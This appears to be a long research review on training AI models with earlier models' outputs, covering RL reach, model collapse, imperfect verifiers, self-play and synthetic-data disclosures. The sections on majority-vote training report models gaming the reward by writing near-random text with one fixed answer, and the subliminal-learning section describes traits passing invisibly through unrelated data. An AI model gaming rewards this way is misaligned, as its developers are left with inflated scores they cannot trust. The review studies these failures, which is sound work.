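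A crossover can occur if RL leaves the model unable to solve a few problems, even if it helps with most of the hard ones. Suppose a benchmark has 60 easy problems, which the base model solves half the time, and 40 hard ones, which it solves 2% of the time. RL raises the success rate to 90% on the easy problems and to 10% on 30 of the hard ones, but lowers it to zero on the other ten.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
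|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 57% |
| 16 | 71% | 84% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 90% |

RL has made three-quarters of the hard problems five times easier, yet the base model still outperforms the RL model when each gets 256 attempts. Yang found the same pattern in real models. Removing the problems lost after RL eliminated every crossover, where the base model overtakes the RL model as attempts increase. Removing an equal number of the hardest problems did not.

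Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss on the same test, so RL doesn't always produce the crossover. Yang also trained a small Qwen model in several ways from the same starting point. Four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts, and at 4,096 attempts they trailed it by 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000. A version trained by SFT on reference solutions led the base model by 24. The reference solutions gave it outside information, much as a stronger teacher's traces would. But the GRPO runs lasted only 100 updates, far fewer than ProRL's, so they can't show what long training would do.

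### Small models with known training data

Outsiders rarely know everything in a public model's pretraining data, so it is hard to tell what counts as new for that model. Several groups have therefore trained small models from scratch on artificial problems.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue of Carnegie Mellon University trained models of 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied RL to problems of different lengths (*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, 2025). They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

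On problems within the pretraining range, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as the first view predicts. On longer problems, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42% when the model trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved. This supports the second view. The gains disappeared when the training problems were already familiar or much too hard.

The base model also needed some exposure to the setting of the problems. In a related experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed the setting of the word problems. When the new setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, RL did not transfer the model's skills to it. When it made up 1%, RL transferred them even to problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining data included only the simplest problems in that setting.

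Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, look more closely at how a new method can appear. They taught a model to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". They then used RL to reward the model for reducing a long string to a target letter within 256 tokens. The harder strings could not be reduced within that limit by applying one rule at a time.

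On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned shortcuts that combined several rules into one step, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a", a step that never appeared in its pretraining data.

Expert iteration on the same problems improved the model faster at first but then levelled off. It trained the model to copy any invalid steps in successful attempts, while GRPO made those steps less likely because they were more common in failed attempts. A developer that trains only on successful attempts may therefore miss methods that RL would find.

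The researchers found similar shortcuts when they used RL to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to simplify logic circuits. Within 16 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 27 of 40 problems on the easiest of the four levels that required shortcuts, and 4 on the hardest. The starting model rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 attempts. But in both experiments, the problems were hard because answer length was limited. If longer answers had been allowed, the starting model might have solved some of the problems one step at a time.

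In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) reached a conclusion closer to the first view. They used SFT to teach a small Qwen model to solve disguised arithmetic problems by working forwards, backwards or both. They then trained it with RL on longer problems, which produced no new methods. Versions taught only one method levelled off at 50% to 60%, while versions taught both reached at least 95%, mainly by learning which method suited which problem.

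The two results may be compatible. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran RL for 500 to 1,000 steps, but the shortcuts in the string experiment began to spread only after about 5,000. The tasks also differed, and only one put pressure on the model to shorten its work.

The kind of reward also matters. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model towards a behaviour it initially showed about 0.5% of the time. Rewarding complete success failed, but rewarding partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50%. Partial rewards give the model more information, because whoever designs them has to specify what counts as progress.

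### Sharpening, and the gap between generating and verifying

A model can improve to some extent without any outside information. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain this by the fact that models are often better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. They define sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards answers with a higher "self-reward", a score that the model itself supplies. The simplest self-reward is the log of the probability that the base model gives the whole answer:

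r_self(y|x) = log π_base(y|x)

Suppose a model begins an answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, four continuations are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 15%. After B, one continuation has a 90% chance, so that complete answer has a probability of 36%. Picking the most likely token at each step produces an answer that starts with A, but the most likely complete answer starts with B. The model can easily compute the probability of a given answer, but finding the most likely one can require an impractical amount of search.

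One way to sharpen a model is to sample many answers, keep the one with the highest self-reward and train the model on it. Huang and colleagues prove that this works if the base model has enough coverage, meaning that good answers are likely enough to turn up in the samples. They also show that a form of RL that deliberately explores unlikely answers can get around this condition, so in theory the base model's usual answers don't always limit what sharpening can achieve.

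Sharpening also doesn't reproduce the gains from RL with a verifier. In the Meituan experiments on borrowed tokens, Zhang and colleagues sharpened base models by favouring answers to which the models already assigned high probability. This added 2 to 4 points on the easier MATH-500 problems, where RL scored about 8 to 12 points higher than sharpening. Sharpening gave no consistent gain on AIME. The sampling method they used worked poorly on long answers, so a better one might do more.

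Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model could gain from its own judgment. If J is the average score of a set of answers, f the model that generates them and g the model that verifies them, the generation–verification gap is:

gap(f, g) = J(f's answers after filtering by g) − J(f's answers)

Suppose a model answers correctly 60% of the time. When it verifies its own answers, it accepts 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 70% of all its answers, and 77% of those are right, so the gap between filtered and unfiltered accuracy is 17 points. If the next model imitates the filtered answers perfectly, it gains those 17 points.

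Song and colleagues had base models from several families check their own answers, and measured the gap in accuracy between the answers each model kept and all the answers it generated. The smallest models had no positive gap, even though they answered some questions correctly. With some ways of asking for a verdict, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew with pretraining compute. But it shrank to zero after a handful of rounds of self-training, regardless of model size, as the models ran out of mistakes they could recognise.

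An external verifier that is always right avoids this limit. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the gap is 1 − p, which reaches zero only when the model always succeeds. The remaining obstacle is problems that the model almost never solves.

### How repeated rounds could extend a model's reach

If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a developer needs about 10,000 samples on average to collect one correct answer. If training on similar problems raises the rate to 1 in 100, a correct answer takes about 100 samples. The developer can use the other 9,900 on problems that previously required too many samples to solve.

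Suppose a solution has n steps and the model gets each one right independently with probability s. Its chance of solving the whole problem is sⁿ. The table shows how that chance changes if two rounds of training raise s from 0.40 to 0.63 and then to 0.79.

| Round | Chance per step | 10-step problem | 20-step problem | 40-step problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 quadrillion |
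| After round 1 | 0.63 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| After round 2 | 0.79 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

With 10,000 samples per problem, the developer can collect solutions to 10-step problems, then 20-step ones, then 40-step ones. Each round only reinforces answers that the current model sometimes produces, which fits the first view. But after two rounds the model solves problems that the original would practically never have solved, and this fits the second view. The original could have solved a 20-step problem too, but 100 million attempts of 5,000 tokens each would use 500 billion tokens.

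*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a similar argument, that RL creates new reasoning paths by improving the individual steps.

All of this assumes that practice on problems the model can solve also improves its success on the steps of problems it can't yet solve. If the model only memorised solutions to the practice problems, its success rate on the 20-step problems would stay at 1 in 100 million however many rounds the developer ran.

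The evidence for transfer is mixed. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models trained on pairs of problems, where the second used the answer to the first, did better on chains of three than models trained on single problems. They scored 69% versus 40% at 4 billion parameters and 78% versus 58% at 30 billion. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied a game in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. Skills learned through RL carried over to larger sets of numbers and to forms of arithmetic expression that the model hadn't practised, though some forms remained difficult.

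*OMEGA* (2025) found much less transfer in mathematics. Models learned two skills well separately through RL but usually failed problems that needed both, and they scored close to zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but training on individual skills wasn't always enough for combined tasks. This may explain the difference, and it suggests that short chains prepare a model for longer ones better than isolated exercises do. A developer running the loop would need to keep adding problems that combine skills and that the model can occasionally solve.

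### The mathematics of 2026

The experiments above used models with at most 32 billion parameters and problems with known answers. In 2026, much larger systems solved problems that no person had solved. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning…* (2026).

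The result rules out the simplest version of the first view, in which a trained system can only repeat solutions people have already written down. The system may have combined known techniques, but nobody had combined them that way. The result doesn't rule out the version that Yue and colleagues defend, which concerns what the base model could produce. A base model trained on most of published mathematics might have had a tiny chance of writing the same proof, and RL, search or a very large number of attempts might then have produced it.

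OpenAI has not disclosed enough about the model's training for outsiders to tell these possibilities apart. They don't know how its base model would have performed with the same number of attempts, how much RL the final model went through, or whether it had learned from earlier models' proofs. The disproof is strong evidence that the whole process can go beyond what people knew, but weak evidence about which part was responsible.

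A company could find out by giving the base model and each later checkpoint the same problem, the same verifier and the same large computing budget. Google DeepMind came close to this test when it compared earlier and later versions of AlphaProof, and found that extra search did not make up for missing training. No comparable test exists for the general-purpose models behind the 2026 results.

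## What goes wrong when the loop is repeated?

When a developer trains each model on the previous one's output, errors and omissions can build up over the rounds just as gains can.

### Model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues gave the best-known warning in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They studied models trained on the unfiltered output of the previous generation. The models first lose rare content, and later settle on a narrow range of outputs that bears little resemblance to the original data.

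Random sampling is enough to cause this. Suppose 1% of the stories in a collection end unhappily, and a model learns that proportion exactly. The model writes 100 stories, and the next model learns the proportion from those. There is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that none of the 100 ends unhappily. If none does, the next model gives unhappy endings zero probability, and so does every later model in the chain.

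If p is the share of unhappy endings, the variance p(1 − p) measures how mixed the stories are. Each round of writing M stories and refitting multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/M. With 100 stories per round, the expected variance falls by 1% each round, and 37% of it remains after 100 rounds. Eventually all the stories have the same kind of ending, with a 99% chance that it is happy.

Shumailov and colleagues prove a similar result for a normal distribution that is repeatedly refitted to its own samples. Its variance goes to zero with probability 1, even though each new estimate of the variance is right on average. The variance shrinks because successive changes multiply. For example, if each refit is equally likely to raise or lower the variance by 50%, the average change is zero, but one rise and one fall leave 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the original variance.

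A developer who samples millions of documents loses very little this way. Sampling at a low temperature does much more damage. The earlier teacher completed "The cat sat on the" with "mat", "sofa" and "moon" at probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, those probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A student that learns these new probabilities and samples at the same temperature writes "moon" less than once in a thousand times.

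Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. They then trained each new generation on text that the previous one had produced through a search for likely continuations. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real text (lower is better), and later generations that saw no original text scored 20 to 28 points worse. By the ninth of these generations, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

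### Keeping the original data

Developers normally keep their old data when they train a new model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared replacing the data with adding to it. They pretrained small language models, with up to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. Each generation of models then wrote a new collection of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the models' error on test stories rose with each generation. When the new stories were added to all the earlier ones, the error stayed level or fell.

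They also worked out the effect for linear regression, where the error can be calculated exactly or bounded. The table gives the error after n generations as a multiple of the first model's error.

| Training data | Formula | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model's output only, fixed amount | n | 10 | 100 |
| Latest model's output only, growing amount | about 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n | 2.9 | 5.2 |
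| Original data plus all later output | at most 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n² | 1.55 | 1.63 |

The last sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow. The middle row shows that a larger data set isn't enough by itself. Likewise, the language models still deteriorated when the synthetic data grew, but more slowly.

Accumulating data worked less well for a model that generated faces. Its error kept rising, though slowly, and it stopped producing details such as glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider collapse avoided if the error stays bounded, even if the synthetic data didn't help.

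A single data point from outside the loop can prevent complete collapse in some simple models, however much synthetic data surrounds it. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) describes a proof of this for exponential families, a group of standard statistical models. The researchers have yet to test it on large neural networks, and one data point could hardly preserve all the rare content in a language model's training data.

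Another remedy changes the loss. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *ForTIFAI*, observed that models assign unusually high probabilities to text they generated themselves. Their loss therefore skips any token to which the model already gives a probability above a threshold, such as 0.9. The journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* has since published the method, as Parker reported in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (2026).

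The researchers tested the new loss on models with about 1 billion parameters. In each round, the latest model regenerated all the earlier data, and the researchers added a new batch of human text. They counted a model as failed when it scored below 75% on a test of facts from the training text, on which guessing would score 50%. With the new loss, a Llama model lasted 2.3 times as long before failing, although the paper's conclusion gives the figure as 1.7.

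The benchmark scores suggest that some of the new loss's benefit is unrelated to collapse. On Wikipedia text, the new loss raised the Llama model's average score by 1.9 points when all the data was human-written and by 1.7 points after five rounds of regeneration. The average fell by more than 6 points over those rounds with either loss.

These experiments are most relevant to text that enters pretraining unchecked. DeepSeek filtered mass-generated web pages for V4 because of this concern. But most of the loops in earlier sections select the outputs before training on them.

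### Selection with an imperfect verifier

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, argue that selection can prevent collapse even when the verifier makes mistakes. Suppose a fraction p of a model's answers are wrong, and the verifier keeps a fraction φ of the right answers and ψ of the wrong ones. The right answers it keeps then outnumber the wrong ones when (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ, or:

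p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

Feng and colleagues prove that this is a sharp threshold for a simple classifier that chooses between two labels and has unlimited data. Below it the student becomes perfectly accurate, and above it the student learns to pick the wrong label every time. The change should be less abrupt on open-ended problems, because wrong answers often differ from one another and the right answer may still be the most common.

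One experiment tested the effect of checking outputs before training on them, using a small network that estimated the eigenvalues of matrices, a standard calculation in linear algebra. A new network trained on 10 million unchecked outputs did worse than the network that produced them, even though that network had learned from only 200,000 correct examples. When a perfect verifier selected the outputs, accuracy nearly doubled. The original network couldn't have made this selection itself. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was accurate to within 1% for 60.4% of matrices, but its top-ranked candidate was that accurate for only 19.2%.

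A more capable model isn't always a better verifier. Feng and colleagues had Llama 2 write news summaries and then selected some of them to train a new copy of the model. Selection by Llama 3, which wrote better summaries, worked about as well as random selection. Llama 2's own selection worked better, perhaps because it tended to select examples that were easy to learn from.

### A 5% error rate on hard problems

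A verifier that looks reliable can still produce mostly bad training data when problems are hard. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. A developer samples 10,000 answers at each level of difficulty:

| Model's success rate | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 250 | 5% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 450 | 31% |
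| 1% | 100 | 495 | 83% |
| 0.1% | 10 | about 500 | 98% |

Once the success rate drops below about 4.8%, most of the answers the verifier accepts are wrong. The model can learn the most new information from the hardest problems, but those problems also produce the most wrong answers that the verifier could accept by mistake.

The effect of further rounds depends on whether the verifier's mistakes are random or consistent. Suppose each new model exactly reproduces the mix of accepted answers on the problems with a 1% success rate. Later rounds filter out most of the remaining wrong answers if the verifier errs at random, but any wrong answers it accepts every time survive every round.

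| After round | Success rate if the verifier errs at random | Success rate if the same answers always fool it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 80% | 17% |
| 3 | 99% | 17% |

In the right-hand column, the verifier accepts everything the model writes from the second round onwards. The developer sees a success rate of 100% when the true rate is 17%, and training can't correct the errors because the verifier no longer rejects any of them.

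A second verifier with an independent 5% error rate would cut the 495 wrong answers to about 25, or 20% of all accepted answers. Running the first verifier again would not help if it accepted the same wrong answers. Developers therefore benefit more from combining different kinds of checks, such as software tests and a reader that looks for shortcuts.

### Rewarding agreement

Some methods use no separate verifier and instead reward a model for giving the answer it gives most often. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 answers to each mathematics problem from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common one and 0 otherwise.

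Rewarding the model for agreeing with itself roughly doubled the base model's average score on three sets of competition problems at its peak. On two of the three training sets, this method matched RL that used the correct answers. On the third and hardest, a collection of 17,398 problems called DAPO, the score peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of what RL with correct answers eventually reached. Accuracy then collapsed while the reward jumped, because the model had begun writing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question, which earns the maximum reward.

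*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a smaller Qwen model trained on science questions. The model was asked to prepare a sugar solution and correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but then gave its final answer as 0. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. All its attempts at each question gave the same answer, so both answers received full reward.

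Even before this stage, the vote rewards a wrong answer whenever it is the most common one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proof that such training pushes the probability of whichever answer was most likely at the start towards 1, whether or not it is correct.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid or delay the collapse:

- They stopped training at the peak, which they could identify by holding out 1% of the DAPO problems with their correct answers.
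- They took the majority answers from the original model and kept them fixed. This was more stable and did about as well, but the labels could no longer improve with the model.
- They trained on only the easiest third of the problems, where the majority was more often right. The score came close to that of RL with correct answers on the full set.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports sharp declines from majority-vote training in three Qwen models. The early gains may also be overstated. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) cites evidence that some gains from training without labels come from test problems that had leaked into a model's earlier training data, and says it is unsettled when such training works.

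### R-Zero and invalid questions

R-Zero, a 2025 method, has a model write the questions as well as the answers. It trains two copies of one base model, a questioner and a solver. The questioner earns the most reward when the solver's most common answer accounts for half of its attempts, which should mean the question is neither too easy nor too hard. The solver then trains on the questions where its attempts agreed moderately often, using its most common answers as labels.

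In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for ten rounds on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. The model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.17 to 49.10 by the third round, then fell to 34.60 by the tenth.

One cause was that many questions had no proper answer. A question that asks for the area of a triangle but gives only two sides will draw several different answers, so it looks moderately difficult. In the first round, 76.5% of sampled questions were valid, but by the fifth only 39.5% were. Selecting for moderate agreement made this worse, as only 27.6% of the questions that passed the filter in the fifth round were valid. The labels also deteriorated, and by the tenth round the solver's majority answer was right on 2% of the valid questions.

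To test whether invalid questions caused some of the damage, the researchers trained the solver on 1,273 questions, of which 507 were invalid. They then repeated the training with those 507 repaired. The average score was 46.54 without the repairs and 49.91 with them.

The paper's own method, R-Quest, first teaches the solver to recognise invalid questions, then rejects questions that the solver considers invalid or too similar to others. Its best score was 51.92, in the tenth round. However, the solver learned to recognise invalid questions from labels produced by GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, and it kept training on some of those examples in every round. The loop therefore started with outside information, though it ran for ten rounds without further help.

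Other self-play systems have levelled off without collapsing. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains models to answer questions by searching, made most of its gains within about 50 training steps, and further rounds added little or nothing. ReST-EM's gains also flattened after a round or two. *MM-Zero* (2026) reports that a model for visual problems was still improving in its fifth round. R-Zero's decline began after its third round, so the number of rounds alone doesn't determine when performance starts to fall. Five rounds may also be too few to rule out a later decline.

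### Less variety to learn from

R-Zero's questions also became repetitive. The five most common types of problem made up 17% of a sample of its training questions in the first round and 69% in the fifth. R-Zero penalises repetition, but it compares the wording, so the questioner could reuse a problem by changing the phrasing or numbers. In the fifth round, R-Zero's software split the most common type into 22 groups.

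A narrower model can score well and still be a poor starting point for the next round. Suppose a new problem can be solved only by a method that the current model uses in 5% of its attempts. In a group of 16 attempts, there is a 56% chance that at least one uses the method. If earlier rounds have cut its use to 0.1% because other methods worked better on the training problems, the chance falls to 1.6%. RL then has little opportunity to reinforce the method, because it rarely appears in a successful attempt. The problems on which the ProRL model did worse after long training, described in the previous section, may be examples of this.

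R-Quest reduces repetition by using a frozen copy of the base model to judge whether two questions are the same task. With this check, the five most common question types made up only 24% of the questions in the fifth round. Comparing each question with 16 others instead of eight produced more variety but lower scores. The researchers suspect that the stricter rule also removed harder versions of familiar problems, which the solver needed. A developer can also preserve variety by starting each round of SFT from the original base model, as Singh and colleagues did, though the training data may still have narrowed.

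### OpenAI's goblins

A loop can also spread habits that nobody intended to teach. The best-documented case is the habit OpenAI's models had of using goblins and gremlins in metaphors. In an April 2026 account, OpenAI traces this habit to a reward for one of ChatGPT's optional personalities.

Users complained in November 2025 that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its verbal habits. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time. After GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase, a second investigation found that the words were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which was instructed to use playful language and show enthusiasm for knowledge. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions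 per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions explained only part of this, so OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare RL outputs that contained the words with outputs that didn't, for the same tasks. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin".

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, use of the rewarded words rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward made the words more common in the model's outputs, some of those outputs became SFT data, and training on that data made the words more common still. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become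 verbal tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress the mentions.

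The audit makes a strong case that the reward started the habit. It is less clear how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from the SFT data, because OpenAI doesn't report training a version without those examples. RL could also have spread the habit directly.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A developer can easily find goblins by searching for the word, but a model can also pass on a trait through data that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, then have it write only continuations of number sequences. A student fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes starts to favour cats too. The effect appeared in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and other researchers found it in a small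 Gemma model.

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect generally disappeared when teacher and student had different base models. A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount d, which includes whatever causes the love of cats. On any given text, their outputs then differ by about Jd, where J describes how the outputs change with the weights. One training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. The part of that movement in the teacher's direction is proportional to:

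d · ηJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖²

This is never negative, so a small step doesn't move the student away from the teacher, even if the text is only numbers. Moving towards the teacher's weights can also give the student the trait. If the student started from unrelated weights, d would not be small and the calculation would no longer apply.

Successive checkpoints from one developer often meet this condition. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, Dev1 and Dev3 from the same base model, and developers who merge specialists usually start the student and its teachers from the same checkpoint. A filter for suspicious words wouldn't catch a trait that spread this way. Pretraining a new base model or using a teacher from another model family should reduce the risk.

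How much this matters in full-scale training is uncertain. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* disputes that the effect is general and attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources by training small added matrices instead of the original weights. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the results on its models can't show whether the effect occurs without LoRA.

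### Which teacher errors pass on

The *ErrOPD* experiments described earlier showed that on-policy distillation with reverse KL offers some protection against learning errors the student almost never makes, such as ending a list one item early. Li and colleagues confirmed that this protection came from the small size of the update. When they changed only the size of the reverse-KL update at the point where the list could end, enlarging it to match forward KL's, the student learned the error within 42 training steps.

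The protection disappears if the student already makes the mistake occasionally. Qwen3 students that initially made it in 0.11% of their outputs reached at least half the teacher's rate of about 19% within the same 42 steps, but students that started at 0.05% did not. Successive checkpoints are likely to share many rare mistakes, so if RL makes one of them more common in the teacher, the teacher could easily pass it on.

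Distillation can pass on a teacher's errors along with its corrections. Before distillation, the student in Li and colleagues' experiment often continued past the end of a list but never stopped early. Its teacher usually stopped in the right place but sometimes stopped one item too soon. Distillation fixed the student's overruns but also taught it to stop early. Distilling from a teacher without this error fixed the overruns just as completely and introduced no new errors.

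Ordinary tests can miss such errors. A model that stops early 20% of the time still assigns a higher probability to continuing, so it makes no mistake when a test always takes the most probable token. Li and colleagues recommend also checking distilled models on randomly sampled outputs, where about one list in five would show the error.

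## How much of the progress of leading models comes from this loop?

No leading developer publishes a figure for how much of its models' ability comes from training on earlier models' outputs, but European law has made the largest ones disclose whether they do this. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe to publish a summary of the training content, and enforcement began in August 2026. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the official template for these summaries has a section on synthetic data.

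### What the companies disclose

The most specific answer is in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that generated synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also used specialised models, some from other companies, in areas where training data was scarce. These models may have written examples for reasoning, coding and safety, among other things. The summary also covers later releases in the same "model lifecycle", presumably including the current GPT-6.2 Astra.

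OpenAI adds that GPT-6 Astra is not a modified or fine-tuned version of an earlier model, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) makes the same statement about GPT-5.5. This suggests that GPT-6 Astra learned from its predecessors' outputs and did not start from their weights.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic's system card for it, the safety and capability report that accompanies a release, lists "synthetic data generated by other models" as part of the training mix. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) found no meaningful change in that part of the card for the current version, Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) says that some of the synthetic data for a sister model, Claude Opus 5, came from Anthropic models that are not on the market. Those models could be large, strong teachers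 of the kind Lambert describes, or small tools for one job.

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Gemini 3 Pro and the models built on it, but not Gemini 4. Google says it relied on the "externally available Gemini 3 family of models" and may also have used fine-tuned internal models. Gemini 3 Pro went on sale in November 2025, and its training data ends in January 2025, so it can hardly have learned from Gemini 3 models that were already public. The statement probably describes later Gemini 3 models, so Gemini 3 Pro's teachers remain unknown.

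| Developer | Model | Where the synthetic data came from | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed specialised models | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | Unnamed models, some of them unreleased Anthropic ones | Not disclosed |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro family | Gemini 3 models, possibly also internal ones | Not disclosed |

OpenAI and Anthropic each report more than 10 trillion tokens of training text in total, but they don't say how much of it is synthetic. It could be 1% or half. They also don't say at which stage they used the synthetic text, which matters because a million examples can change a model more in supervised fine-tuning than when scattered through pretraining.

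The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, grades the summaries. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AIAL criticizes their ambiguous language, including in the sections on synthetic data. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and lists GPT-5.6 Sol as having no summary. Since GPT-5.6 is one of GPT-6 Astra's named sources, outsiders may be unable to trace the newer model's sources back further than GPT-5.6.

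A year earlier, companies disclosed even less. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes data from the public internet, partners, users, human trainers and researchers, but does not mention model-written text. Companies probably disclose more now because of the new law more than because of any new practice. OpenAI's investigation of the goblin habit, for instance, found that model outputs had been reaching its SFT data. The disclosures show that the three companies train on model-written data, but contain almost no information about how much it contributes.

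### Larger teachers at Meta and Google

Meta and Google have described one use of distillation in more detail, and both used a teacher larger than the student. In April 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* announced Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had distilled during pretraining from Llama 4 Behemoth, an unreleased model with nearly 2 trillion parameters. Maverick learned partly from the actual next tokens and partly from Behemoth's predicted probabilities, in proportions that changed during training. Behemoth was still in training but already scored 73.7% on GPQA Diamond, compared with Maverick's 69.8%.

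Google distils its smaller models. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes training models of "Flash" size and below on a larger model's token probabilities, with only a limited number stored at each position to save space. An internal Google draft from August 2024, *Search GenAI <> Gemini v3*, which became public through the US Justice Department, discusses a small Gemini 3 model dedicated to Search and mentions "codistillation" from a model called v3-M. Codistillation usually means that teacher and student train at the same time.

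These students are cheaper versions of a stronger model the company already had. They account for much of the progress customers see in fast, inexpensive models, but not for the capabilities of Behemoth or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Claude 3.5 Opus and Orion

In 2024, many people suspected that leading companies were keeping their strongest models private and using them as teachers. Anthropic had announced a large model called Claude 3.5 Opus but never released it, while the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unexpectedly good. In December 2024, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic had finished training Opus and had used it to write synthetic data and score answers for Sonnet.

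Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied this in January 2025. Willison (2025), in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, quotes his statement that no "larger or more expensive model" was involved in training 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder also interpreted the statement as denying the Opus story, in *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*.

Amodei was in a position to know, and no public evidence contradicts his denial, so it outweighs the reports. But it rules out only a larger or more expensive teacher, not an earlier Claude model of the same size or smaller. Amodei also said Sonnet was trained 9 to 12 months before the denial, or in early 2024. That fits the version Anthropic released in June 2024, but it is unclear whether it fits the improved version released under the same name in October.

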